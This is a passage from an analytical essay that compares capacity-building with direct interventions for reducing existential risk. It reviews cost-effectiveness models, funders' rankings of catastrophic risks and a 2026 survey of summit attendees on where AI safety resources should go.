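The model starts with a list of possible measures. Each has a cost and leaves a certain yearly probability of global catastrophe, and Barrett enters uncertain numbers as ranges. The funder picks the measure that removes the most probability per dollar. Research is worth buying as long as the whole package, with the cost of the research added to the cost of the measure, still removes more probability per dollar than the best choice without research. The highest price worth paying makes the two equal:

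value of research = (cost of old choice × risk removed by new choice ÷ risk removed by old choice) − cost of new choice

A computer draws 10,000 sets of values from the ranges and averages the results. As an invented example, suppose that without research a funder would spend $10 billion on a measure that lowers the yearly risk by 2 in a million, and that research would reveal another measure that lowers it by 3 in a million at the same cost. The funder could pay up to $5 billion for that research, because $15 billion for a reduction of 3 in a million is the same rate as $10 billion for 2 in a million.

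Barrett's own example has two measures. The first, tracking and deflecting asteroids, works only against objects that telescopes can easily see. The second, a year's food for everyone on Earth, would also help after a nuclear war or the impact of a dark comet. Barrett assumed that each measure would cut the risks it addresses by between 10% and 90%. His most likely estimate for the yearly chance of a catastrophic nuclear war was 1 in 10,000, and his maximum was 1 in 1,000.

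| | Asteroid tracking and deflection | Food stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $7.5 billion | $1,800 billion |
| Yearly risk removed per dollar, counting nuclear war | 4 × 10^-17 | 1 × 10^-16 |
| Yearly risk removed per dollar, leaving out nuclear war | 4 × 10^-17 | 2 × 10^-18 |

The stockpile is 2.5 times as cost-effective as deflection if the analysis includes nuclear war, but deflection is 20 times as cost-effective as the stockpile if it doesn't. The capacity objective in the earlier illustration likewise lost most of its value when the scorer credited it with reducing only one danger.

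Perfect information about the risks and the measures would be worth $2 billion if the analysis includes nuclear war and $400 million if it doesn't. The first sum is about 0.1% of the cost of the stockpile, and the second is about 5% of the cost of asteroid deflection. Real research would be worth less, because it never removes all doubt. Someone who thinks of capacity-building purely as research to guide decisions could conclude that it deserves a small share of effort.

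That conclusion would go too far, because trained specialists also carry out the measures, and the formula doesn't count that benefit. Barrett left out budget limits, the actual cost of research and the timing of decisions, and acknowledged that no single, well-funded actor has reducing these risks as its main aim. A foundation with $10 billion could never buy the full stockpile, so it would gain much less from learning that the stockpile was the better choice.

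### Early dangers and late ones

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) models when to do work that reduces risk. It splits AI safety into two problems, depending on whether AI of roughly human level arrives within 20 years or in 20 to 70 years. As in Ord's argument, the early case favours direct research, while the later one leaves time for capacity-building.

The difficulty of both problems is unknown, and Cotton-Barratt derives diminishing returns from that uncertainty. Suppose a problem is equally likely to need 10 to 100 researcher-years, 100 to 1,000, or 1,000 to 10,000, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale within each range. Going from 10 researcher-years to 100 then adds a third to the chance of success. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 also adds a third, but takes a hundred times as much extra work. The chance of success rises with the logarithm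 of the work done, so the value of an extra year of work is roughly proportional to 1/x, where x is the total work done by the deadline.

The value of work on the early problem, relative to work on the later one, is then a product of three ratios:

(chance of early ÷ chance of late) × (relevance of today's work to early ÷ to late) × (total work on late ÷ total work on early)

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute. The median answers were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, an extra unit of work was about three times as valuable if it addressed the early problem, even though people were only about a fifth as likely to face that problem as the later one.

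This calculation ignores growth. A second version assumes that work on each problem grows exponentially and that a 1% boost today remains a 1% boost permanently. With logarithmic returns, the boost is then worth the same whenever the deadline comes. The comparison depends only on the chance of facing each problem and how much work people have already done on it, since a small field is easier to enlarge by 1%. Multiplying the medians for these, 0.22 and 3, gives 0.66, so work on the later problem comes out about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt chose the two versions to err in opposite directions and thought the truth lay between them. He suggested a portfolio of separate efforts for the two cases, and thought that work on the later one should aim mainly to attract more work.

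The inputs are weak estimates from five to eight people at one institute, whose answers for the ratio of total work ran from 1.4 to 30. With every factor at its lowest or highest answer, the first version's result ranges from about 0.1 to about 150. The dates have also moved since then. Ord's 2026 forecast puts more than half of the probability of transformative AI within the next 20 years, which would raise the first ratio from 0.22 to at least 1. With the other medians unchanged, even the growth version would then favour the early problem by at least three to one. But the other medians would have changed too, because the field has grown.

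Cotton-Barratt also assumed that averting a catastrophe early is worth as much as averting one late. Forethought estimates that, if humanity avoids an AI takeover, the future is worth 30 to 50% more if AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 rather than 2027. A factor of that size would lower the 3.3 to between 2.2 and 2.5, a modest change compared with the spread in the other inputs.

A movement cannot keep growing forever, and one that only recruited would never work on the risks themselves, so at some point direct work must become a better use of time than recruiting. In a foreword to an earlier model of movement growth, Cotton-Barratt (2017) added that a larger community is not always better. For some problems, the ideal might be quite a small group of very well-placed people, because each additional member makes coordination harder.

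### Dividing one budget: an illustration

A simpler hypothetical case shows how much depends on diminishing returns. Suppose the danger has probability p of arriving before new capacity matures. Each unit of work invested in capacity produces g units of later work, and each of these later, better-aimed units is worth r times as much as a unit of direct work today. Direct work done now helps whenever the danger arrives, but capacity helps only if the danger arrives after it matures.

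With constant returns, a unit of direct work is worth 1, and a unit of capacity is worth (1 − p)gr on average. Capacity is therefore the better use of the budget when (1 − p)gr exceeds 1. If g is 3 and r is 1.5, then gr is 4.5 and the break-even value of p is about 0.78. A funder should then spend the whole budget on capacity if they put p at 0.77, but none of it if they put p at 0.79.

With logarithmic returns the jump disappears. If x out of a budget B goes to direct work, the expected value is:

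p × ln(x) + (1 − p) × ln(x + gr(B − x))

This is greatest when the direct share, x ÷ B, equals p·gr ÷ (gr − 1), capped at 1. At p = 0.5 the direct share is about 64%. If returns were constant, the best choice on the same estimates of p, g and r would be to spend the whole budget on capacity.

| Chance that danger comes first (p) | Direct share, constant returns, gr = 4.5 | Direct share, logarithmic returns, gr = 2 | gr = 4.5 | gr = 100 |
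|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 20% | 13% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 50% | 32% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 64% | 51% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 100% | 90% | 71% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 91% |

As gr grows, the direct share falls toward p but never below it. Even at Ord's figure of a hundred later hours for each early one, a funder who thinks there is a 50% chance that the danger comes first should put about half of the budget into direct work. Once capacity multiplies effort several times over, an accurate estimate of when the danger will come matters more than an accurate estimate of the multiplier.

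The formula gives direct work's share of everyone's combined spending. Suppose other funders have already spent as much on direct work as the whole new budget, B. The combined pool is then 2B, and about 64% of it, or 1.29B, should go to direct work. Others have already supplied 1B of that, so the new funder should put only 29% of its budget into direct work. If existing direct work is worth at least 1.8 times the new budget, all the new money should go to capacity. A small foundation can therefore be right to fund only training, if it has checked what others fund. Counting existing work also removes an oddity: under the formula, a world with no direct work would otherwise be infinitely bad.

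Separate scores for the two objectives don't show how the value of additional spending on each depends on the current split. With a budget of 100 split evenly and p at 0.5, the next dollar of direct work is worth 44% more than the next dollar of capacity. If direct work already gets 80 of the 100, the next dollar of capacity is worth 44% more. Two experts who agree on p, g and r could therefore rank the objectives in opposite orders because they assume different current spending. At the best split, the next dollar is worth the same for either objective, so an accurate scorer would give both the same score. Scores for the next dollar show which objective should get more money, but not how much more.

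The logarithm is only one form of diminishing returns. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models how an AI developer divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In this model, each use has a coefficient, and its share is proportional to the square of that coefficient. Coefficients of 2, 1 and 1 give shares of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. With the same coefficients, logarithmic returns would give 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, while constant returns would give everything to the use with a coefficient of 2.

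### When each kind of work needs the other

The illustration adds direct work and capacity together. In practice, one may be of little use without the other, as when researchers solve a safety problem but have no way to persuade developers to use the solution.

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) builds this possibility into a model of a single funder with about $4 billion for reducing risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Each year the funder spends some on research and some on influence over how others develop AI, and invests the rest. Research and influence together determine how well prepared the world is, and the model's user sets how far one can replace the other. The funder divides the money to maximise the chance that AGI turns out well, whenever it arrives.

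Given Cook and Corlouer's inputs, the funder should usually spend between 5% and 35% of its capital each year. They thought donors were spending at most 3% in 2022. The funder should spend at the highest rate if AGI is likely by 2030 and safety is hard to achieve. In every scenario, roughly half of the spending goes to research and half to influence.

The even split depends on guesses about how well research and influence can replace each other. If they are perfect substitutes, nearly all the money goes to research, which is cheaper on these inputs. If they are very poor substitutes, the funder has to spend quickly on influence, because the field has much less of it. Cook and Corlouer warn that different diminishing returns could also easily change the split. The split is not between direct work and capacity, because their "research" includes skilled researchers as well as their findings,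 and their "influence" includes personal connections as well as laws already passed.

They also replaced the logarithm with an S-shaped curve, on which the first efforts achieve little, later ones a lot, and the last ones little again. Raising the starting budget from $400 million to $4 billion lifts the model's measure of success from 0.09 to 0.32, and another tenfold increase lifts it to 0.67. With logarithmic returns, the two gains would be equal. On the lower part of an S-shaped curve, spreading money thinly is a mistake, and a funder with little money does better to save until it can afford enough work to make a difference. A modest training programme could then deserve a low score on its own but a high one as part of a large plan.

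### What estimates for direct interventions look like

All these models need an estimate of how much risk a dollar removes. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, produced one for the risk that biological weapons cause human extinction. Their programme would bring every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards, at a cost of about $250 billion over a century. They calculated:

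cost per life-year = cost ÷ (expected events in a century × life-years lost per event × share of the risk removed)

The World Bank had suggested that such a programme would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that it would remove only 1% of the extinction risk, because anyone able to make a weapon that could cause extinction would probably design it to defeat medical defences. They put the loss from extinction at about 10^16 life-years. In an informal survey at a 2008 conference, the median estimate of the chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction this century was 2%. At that level of risk, the programme would cost 12.5 cents per life-year saved. Under two more cautious models of the risk, the cost is between $18 and $1,600. If the calculation counts only the prevention of attacks that kill 10,000 to 100,000 people, the cost rises to between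 $250,000 and $2.5 million.

The low figures depend on counting distant generations. When Millett and Snyder-Beattie discounted future benefits by 5% a year, the cost rose to between $1,300 and $52,000 on the survey's figures, and to between $190,000 and $16 million on the cautious models. Rich countries typically consider anything below $100,000 reasonable in health care. The figures depend just as much on the assumption that the programme would remove 1% of the extinction risk. If it removed 0.1%, every figure for that risk would be ten times higher, and nobody has measured which percentage is closer to the truth. Millett and Snyder-Beattie recommended paying for more research on these risks before committing large sums.

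*Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) compares preparation for a collapse of industry with research on AGI safety. An extreme solar storm, high-altitude nuclear explosions or a coordinated cyber attack could disable electricity over much of the world. The preparations would cost roughly $30 million to $50 million and consist of a backup shortwave radio network, tested instructions for farming and transport without industry, and government response plans.

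The comparison uses two sets of inputs, one largely from Denkenberger and a poll of the audience at a 2018 effective altruism conference, and the other from Sandberg. The table shows how many times as cost-effective the preparations are, on average, as AGI safety research once spending on AGI safety has reached $3 billion.

| Money spent on the preparations | Denkenberger and poll | Sandberg |
|---|---|---|
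| Next dollar now | 5,000 | 20 |
| Average dollar of the whole programme | 100 | 0.2 |
| Last dollar of the programme | 20 | 0.05 |

On Sandberg's inputs, the preparations start out 20 times as cost-effective as AGI safety research, falling to one-twentieth as cost-effective by the end of the programme. This is because Denkenberger and colleagues assume logarithmic returns and count less than $100,000 of earlier direct spending, which makes the first dollars extremely valuable. With constant returns, every dollar would be worth the average, and AGI safety research would be five times as cost-effective as the preparations on the same inputs. A few very favourable cases raise the average for AGI safety research, so even with an average ratio of 0.2, the model gives a 76% chance that the preparations are more cost-effective.

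The columns differ partly because they rest on different estimates of how much preparation would help. The poll answers implied that about $30 million of preparation would remove 40% of the long-term harm from a global loss of industry, while Sandberg's estimate was 3%. The poll was also coarse, because people chose between ranges such as 1 to 10% and 10 to 100%, and the analysis replaced each range with a single number.

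Denkenberger and colleagues tested how much the result for the next dollar depends on the inputs. AGI safety became the better choice only when they set seven inputs to pessimistic values in the first set and four in Sandberg's. The result is therefore fairly robust to errors in individual inputs, but they did not test the assumption that returns are logarithmic. They do give a practical reason to expect the first dollars to achieve a lot, which is that collecting instructions for making hand tools and giving them to a few governments and radio owners would cost very little.

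### The missing estimate for capacity-building

Both studies evaluate measures that consist largely of capacity-building. Better health systems would keep most of their value even if engineered diseases vanished, and the radio network would be useful after several kinds of disaster. But neither study covers a course for specialists, a new research institute or a campaign for political support, and there seems to be no estimate for such work that uses comparable methods and units. Evaluators can count the researchers or years of research that a programme adds. To compare the programme with a health system or a radio network, they would also need to know how much a year of research reduces existential risk, and at present they can only guess. This difficulty could bias scores against capacity-building.

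A funder can also ask how much a capacity-building programme would have to achieve to be worth funding. Millett and Snyder-Beattie point out that in 2017 the support unit for the treaty against biological weapons had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year. The organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons had a budget of about $77 million and more than 450 posts. Giving the biological treaty an organisation of that size for a century would cost $7.7 billion at constant prices, or about 3% of the cost of the $250 billion health programme. To be equally cost-effective, it would need to remove about 0.03% of the extinction risk from biological weapons, compared with the 1% assumed for the health programme. This threshold is the same in all three of their risk models because the size of the risk cancels out. It gives experts a shared question to assess, although they may still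 disagree about whether 450 officials could achieve that much.

The unknown value of research also cancels out when a funder compares training with direct work in the same field. Suppose it costs $200,000 to employ an existing researcher for a year, and a course adds one researcher-year of the same quality for every $20,000 it spends. The course looks ten times as cost-effective only if its graduates' salaries are left out. If the same budget covers those salaries, the extra year costs $220,000, and the funder would do better to hire someone already trained. The course is a good investment when the funder has money for salaries but cannot find enough people to hire. In that case the funder should pay for both the course and the salaries, since neither would add any research without the other.

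## Scores given by policy teams and funders

Policy teams and funders have had to rank capacity-building without a good estimate of how much it reduces existential risk. Most relied on informal judgment. Some published their scores, while others published only the objectives they chose.

### From 107 proposals to three

In 2016, six researchers funded by Finland's foreign ministry looked for the best ways for diplomats and international organisations to reduce existential risk. The recommendation on pandemic exercises discussed earlier comes from their report, the Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017).

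They collected 107 proposals from their own brainstorming, a workshop at the Oxford Martin School, and a joint session of two research centres on existential risk at Oxford and Cambridge. They then removed duplicates and any proposals that were too general to imply a clear course of action, so specific that only one actor could pursue them, or irrelevant to the international community.

Each team member scored the remaining proposals independently and in random order on how difficult they would be to carry out, how much value they would create, and how many resources already went towards them. These criteria correspond closely to tractability, importance and neglectedness. The team kept the 15 proposals with the highest combined scores. It also added two that had narrowly missed the cut, because their categories would otherwise have disappeared from the list. After closer study, the team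 narrowed the 17 to six, and then to three.

The Global Priorities Project did not publish the scores, the scale or how it combined the criteria, so readers cannot calculate an average for each kind of objective or tell which two proposals were not selected.

The team distinguished direct interventions from capacity-building only to check that its list was broad enough. It treated the distinction as a spectrum, with dismantling nuclear weapons near the direct end, advocating more research near the capacity-building end, and training in safe disarmament in between. It thought capacity-building often suits new or poorly understood risks and can let a small group improve how others use much larger resources. It also thought capacity is valuable only because it makes later direct work possible.

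The appendix gives the team's decisions on 16 of the shortlisted ideas. By the definitions used here, about ten are capacity-building, five are direct, and pandemic planning is borderline. The team merged four capacity-building ideas into one proposal to build international attention to existential risk. These were a course for diplomats, cost-benefit rules that count future generations, lobbying the United Nations, and a UN centre for existential risk. The team added a study of technology and diplomacy to a proposal for more research funding, and dropped four other ideas, including a forecasting body and support for whistleblowers.

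The team dropped three of the five direct ideas: compulsory insurance for research on dangerous pathogens, agreements on emergency stockpiles, and a prize for cheaper virus surveillance. It reworked the other two, turning a treaty for extreme climate change into rules for geoengineering research, and a plan to scan papers for dangerous content into an agreement between publishers. The team later dropped the publishers' agreement too, and abandoned research funding after feedback from a workshop.

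The three final recommendations were rules for research on reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth, international exercises for engineered pandemics, and building attention to existential risk. All three would work largely through capacity, although two concern a specific danger. The team expected the exercises to help mainly by raising awareness of how well prepared countries were, citing a smallpox exercise that had helped persuade the American government to buy enough vaccine for every citizen. The research rules would mainly help by allowing safe research and starting a process that could later govern the technology's use.

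The case for attention-building was the least certain. The team thought governments could adopt every measure it suggested without any tangible result. It recommended the work anyway, partly because convincing even one senior official to take up the cause could matter a great deal. It also wanted the work to start early because international action is slow. The protocol banning blinding laser weapons, for example, came into force 12 years after a country first raised the issue.

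The result suggests that capacity-building is a good use of diplomats' time, but it is weaker evidence about how other people should spend theirs. The team had excluded proposals that mainly concerned a particular research community, and it dropped the insurance scheme partly because the scheme was a matter for synthetic biologists. Foreign ministries can hold exercises, negotiate declarations and train officials more easily than they can develop a vaccine.

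### A foundation's spreadsheet

Open Philanthropy, an American funder that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, ranked global catastrophic risks in a public spreadsheet. The spreadsheet has no date, but its entry on AI links to a grant programme from 2015. Staff gave each entry a priority from 1 (highest) to 5 and a goal, such as hiring a specialist. They rated the level of risk and the opportunities for a philanthropist to reduce it. Other columns covered the likelihood and consequences of two scenarios over the next 100 years, one more damaging than the other. The ratings were informal, and most were in words. A selection shows how they relate to the priorities:

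| Entry | Level of risk | Opportunities for a philanthropist | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | High | Relatively strong | 1 |
| Geoengineering | Medium-high | Possibly very strong | 2 |
| Geomagnetic storms | Medium-low | Relatively strong | 2 |
| Artificial intelligence | High | Highly uncertain | 2 |
| Other cross-cutting work | Not rated | To be determined | 2 |
| Food security | Medium, highly uncertain | Highly uncertain | 3 |
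| Nuclear weapons | Medium-high | Few remaining | 3 |
| Disaster shelters | Medium-low, highly uncertain | Few remaining | 5 |

The priorities were for the foundation's next steps, so they depended on more than the level of risk. AI posed a high risk but came second because a major donor had just entered the field and staff did not know how much room remained for other funders. Geomagnetic storms, which can damage electrical grids, posed a much lower risk but tied for second because the opportunities looked better.

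"Other cross-cutting work" is the entry closest to capacity-building, although the spreadsheet does not define it. It also came second, even though staff had not rated the risk or the opportunities. They marked the scenario columns as not applicable because different interventions would apply to different risks. The entry's priority therefore reflects an intention to look at particular grants, and is weak evidence that such work is as valuable as work on AI. Staff also described food security and disaster shelters as cross-cutting and placed them third and fifth.

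Much of the capacity-building was in the rows for specific risks. The goal for geoengineering was to make infrastructure-building grants, and the suggested work included building capacity and developing institutions to govern research. For biosecurity, the suggestions ranged from stockpiling medical countermeasures to improving plans and response capacity. Biosecurity's first place therefore covers both kinds of work and doesn't show that direct interventions ranked higher than capacity-building.

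### Movement-building and named risks on one list

In *Which cause is most effective?*, an early list from before 2016, the career advisers at 80,000 Hours scored 11 causes, including movement-building and catastrophic risks, from 1 (low relative to the others) to 5 (very high). They called the scores informed guesses and used "uncrowdedness" to mean neglectedness.

| Cause | Importance | Tractability | Uncrowdedness |
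|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritisation research (working out which causes and projects do the most good) | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Promoting effective altruism | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Global catastrophic risks | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Improving decision making | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The marks for the two leading capacity-building causes total 14 each, and those for global catastrophic risks total 11. Tractability accounts for two of the three points of difference. 80,000 Hours was very uncertain about which interventions would reduce catastrophic risks, and worried that research into the dangers of synthetic biology could accidentally help someone discover a harmful use. By contrast, it had evidence that promoting effective altruism worked. Every dollar invested in GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Giving What We Can had moved more than $7 to high-priority projects.

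However, that evidence concerns money moved, and GiveWell had identified global health as a promising area for donors. It does not show that a larger movement would know how to prevent an engineered pandemic. If uncertainty about how to do so makes direct work less tractable, it should also make recruiting people for that work less tractable. As another reason for caution, the staff acknowledged that 80,000 Hours and its parent charity worked on both of the top causes themselves.

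Capacity-building did not always score higher than direct interventions. Improving decision making scored a total of 9, two points below global catastrophic risks, although better decisions could help with many dangers.

In 2016, 80,000 Hours published new scores on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean that extra work on a problem is ten times as effective. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, risks from AI came first of ten areas and were over a thousand times as promising as health in developing countries, which came last, a gap of more than six points. The only other "recommended" areas were two capacity-building causes, promoting effective altruism and prioritisation research, and the other seven were only "sometimes recommended". Risks from AI had therefore overtaken both capacity-building causes, but these still ranked above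 most of the list.

One possible reason is that AI now had its own entry. In the earlier list it shared an entry with asteroids, pandemics and nuclear weapons, so its score depended partly on theirs. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* warns that someone could make a problem look more or less pressing by defining it differently. The staff may also have become more worried about AI. The published rankings do not separate the two effects.

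According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, scorers began to count only resources that people intentionally devote to a problem when rating its neglectedness. This also matters for capacity-building because it excludes most ordinary spending on education, which made broad work look crowded in Ord's comparison.

A later 80,000 Hours profile, *Building effective altruism*, replaced the marks with rough estimates in words. It estimated that the movement could eventually do as much good as reducing the risk of human extinction by between 1% and 10%. Organisations building the movement had a combined budget of about $25 million in 2019, and doubling spending might achieve around 10% of the potential benefit. These figures imply that doubling the budget would do as much good as reducing extinction risk by 0.1% to 1%. 80,000 Hours called its estimates of the movement's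 potential extremely rough and advised readers to treat the profile with some scepticism because 80,000 Hours belongs to the movement.

In April 2024, 80,000 Hours still listed three capacity causes under "Capacity building", separately from its top risks. It removed them from the ranking in June 2025. Its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) explains that these "meta" problems had always been difficult to rank against the problems they are meant to help with. 80,000 Hours still considered such work very valuable and noted that its own strategy is an example of it. By June 2026, it listed field-building for AI safety and for effective altruism as career paths, although AI-enhanced decision making was among its emerging priorities.

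The 80,000 Hours list of problems now covers which problem to work on, while the career pages cover how to work on it. A person can choose AI risk as a problem and field-building as a career, so a high rank for AI is not a score for direct work. Nor does the list show that 80,000 Hours has lost interest in capacity-building.

The current ranking is also not independent of the big funders. 80,000 Hours draws mainly on research and advice from people working on effective altruism, AI and existential risk, and gives Coefficient Giving and Forethought as examples. In the forum discussion *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, a reader noted that all six external advisers named on its website had close ties to effective altruism and longtermism (the view that improving the long-term future is a major moral priority). A staff member replied that there were many other advisers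 whom the website did not name. Agreement between 80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups of experts.

### A cost-benefit test for governments

Governments have a standard test for safety spending, which compares its cost with the value of the lives it saves. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this test to a package of American measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They argue that the package is worth its cost even if future generations do not count.

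They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. With a world population below 9 billion, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in one. The package would cost less than $400 billion over a decade, and they assume that it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation is then:

0.1 percentage points × 5/9 × 330 million Americans ≈ 181,500 lives saved in expectation

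181,500 lives × $7 million per life ≈ $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 ≈ $646 billion

The $7 million is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death, and is the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses. The last line discounts the benefit by 7% a year, on the cautious assumption that the government pays everything at the start and the benefit arrives only after ten years. About $517 billion of the benefit would go to Americans already alive. With a reduction of 0.5 points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

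The weakest input is the 0.1-point reduction in risk, which is a judgment rather than a measurement. Shulman and Thornley defend it as a low bar, since the package would have to prevent a catastrophe in only 1 of every 1,000 worlds like ours. On their cautious figures, the package breaks even if it reduces risk by about 0.06 points. That is about one-thirtieth of the total risk over the decade, which they put at about 1.85%, based largely on Ord's estimates.

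The package combines direct interventions, including vaccines, protective equipment and wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, with capacity-building, including laboratory training, more staff for the Biological Weapons Convention, and research on AI safety and governance. Because a single estimate of risk reduction covers the whole package, the capacity measures pass the test only as part of it, and the calculation doesn't show which of them would pass alone.

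Discounting is one of several features of the test that favour direct measures. Suppose a training programme costs the same $400 billion and reduces risk by the same 0.1 points, but takes 20 years instead of ten. At a discount rate of 7% a year, its benefit falls from $646 billion to about $328 billion, and the programme fails the test. At 3%, the benefit is about $700 billion, and the programme passes. The choice of discount rate can therefore decide the result, even when the programme's cost and effect on risk stay the same.

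Another reason the scores differ is the evidence available. Shulman and Thornley can justify the pandemic measures without forecasting an unprecedented disaster. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 happen about once a century, and COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is therefore worth up to $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures would cost. There is no comparable record for estimating the value of a new institute that studies AI governance.

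But capacity-building is often so cheap that it needs to achieve very little to justify its cost. For example, the package would raise the budget of the treaty against biological weapons to $80 million a year, or $800 million over the decade. At the same value per life and discount rate, that spending breaks even if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in a million.

The 80,000 Hours estimate for movement-building is not comparable with the estimate for the $400 billion package. The first is a rough guess about a movement's potential, expressed as an equivalent reduction in extinction risk, while the second is a deliberately cautious estimate for a disaster that kills at least 5 billion people. Comparing them directly would make movement-building look 1,600 times as cost-effective as the package, based on an extra $25 million a year for a decade and a reduction of 0.1 percentage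 points.

The test also disfavours some measures that few people would call capacity-building. Refuges, where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation, would save few people now alive, so they do badly when only the present generation counts. Shulman and Thornley would also count what citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. At $5 per American per year, this would justify spending $1.65 billion a year, which they think is enough for extensive refuges. The same adjustment could help capacity-building that takes many decades to produce benefits.

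The calculation leaves out advocacy, which is one kind of capacity-building. Shulman and Thornley think politicians have little incentive to prevent catastrophes, and that people willing to bear the cost should raise public support and put the measures on the political agenda. The $646 billion depends on this advocacy succeeding. If a campaign raised the chance that the government funds the package by one percentage point, its expected net benefit would be about $2.5 billion, before subtracting the cost of the campaign. A government deciding whether to buy vaccines would have no reason to count that benefit, but a foundation choosing between vaccines and advocacy should.

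### The exercises compared

Each exercise scored different things, so the last column of the table compares positions within one exercise and not the size of any gap.

| Exercise | Scorers | Criteria | Which kind came out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Priorities Project, 2017 | The six authors, with advice from specialists | Difficulty, value and existing resources | Capacity-building in the final recommendations; scores unpublished |
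| Open Philanthropy's spreadsheet, about 2015 | Foundation staff | Informal ratings of risk and opportunities | Unclear: biosecurity first, with both kinds of work; cross-cutting work joint second |
| 80,000 Hours, before 2016 | Its staff | Importance, tractability and uncrowdedness, from 1 to 5 | Capacity-building, in two of three cases |
| 80,000 Hours, 2016, as reported by Effective Altruism Concepts | 80,000 Hours | Importance, tractability and neglectedness, on a logarithmic scale | A named risk (AI), with two capacity causes in the same top group |
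| Shulman and Thornley | The two authors | Value of lives saved against cost | Neither: one estimate for a mixed package |

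## What surveys of specialists found

The lists in the previous section came from small teams, while surveys put similar questions to dozens or hundreds of people. Five surveys bear on the priority of capacity-building, although none was designed to compare it with direct interventions. To make that comparison, a reader has to classify the survey items as one or the other, and in several cases the classification determines which kind ranks higher.

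### Summit attendees in February 2026

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for leading figures in work on existential risk, run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. Before the 2026 meeting, the organisers asked attendees how people working on existential risk should divide their resources, and 59 agreed to make their answers public. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI, defined as AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, was 2033.

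One question listed 14 sub-fields and let each person choose up to three that most needed significantly more resources. About nine of the 58 people who answered (15%) chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States were chosen most often.

Field-building was not in this leading group, which is surprising because attendees broadly agreed in their memos for the meeting that AI safety lacked talent more than money. One respondent's comment suggests a reason. This person thought recruiting experienced people who could found and run organisations was much more important than recruiting beginners, and believed that most existing fellowships act as internship programmes for the AI companies. Someone with that opinion wants more of one kind of field-building and less of another, but the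 survey had a single option for both.

| Sub-field | Place | Kind | What could change the sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocacy | Leading group | Capacity-building | The campaign may be for one specific safeguard |
| Policy and governance | Leading group | Either | A rule against one danger is direct, a new agency is capacity |
| Corporate advocacy | Leading group | Either | Persuading a company to withhold a model is direct |
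| China–US relations | Leading group | Mostly capacity-building | A treaty on one technology would be direct |
| Technical AI safety research | Tenth | Mostly direct | Research also trains people and adds knowledge |

Only advocacy clearly counts as capacity-building, because by definition it increases political support. One respondent said the aim is to lay the groundwork now so that society responds as well as possible if a smaller AI crisis comes. The result therefore favours this form of capacity-building, and is weaker evidence about courses, institutes or recruitment.

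Tenth place also doesn't show that attendees thought little of technical research. Each could choose at most three options, so if all of them had ranked it fourth, it would have received no votes. The question was about extra resources, so a valuable field that already had plenty of money could score badly. The sample was small too. Even if the attendees were a random sample of a wider field, support for technical research in that field could be anywhere from about 8% to 27%. The average option would have received 21% if everyone used all three choices, so technical research might be no less popular than the average option.

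*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) cites the survey as support. It was written by the head of a think tank that does advocacy on AI risk, an interest disclosed at the start. The essay argues that good safety practices already exist, but companies do not adopt them because of competitive pressure, and governments do not enforce them because few senior policymakers believe in the danger. It adds that changing their minds takes many conversations, and that the field pays too few people to have them. It estimates that American AI safety has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. Under the logarithmic returns used in the models above, if the two kinds of work mattered equally overall, the next advocate would be worth 3.6 times as much as the next researcher. Attendees could therefore have preferred advocacy without thinking research less important.

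The essay gives screening of synthetic DNA orders as an example of a neglected practice, one that governments have discussed for years without making it compulsory. Scorers could class a campaign for screening as capacity-building if they look at its method, or as part of a direct intervention if they look at its goal. The essay measures progress by how many policymakers have moved from knowing that serious people are worried to championing safety even when it hurts them somewhat. That measure fits capacity-building better, because such policymakers would be useful for other laws too.

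The essay also cites AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% under roughly today's conditions and about 7% under a strong international agreement to slow development. Greenblatt has since estimated a smaller reduction. Under the original estimates, a campaign that made the agreement one percentage point more likely would lower the risk by 0.38 percentage points. The survey did not cover how likely advocacy is to achieve that. Advocacy can also do harm, for example by making AI policy partisan or locking in bad rules. The essay responds that AI policy is already partisan and the existing rules are already flawed.

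### The split by timelines and the objection to the sample

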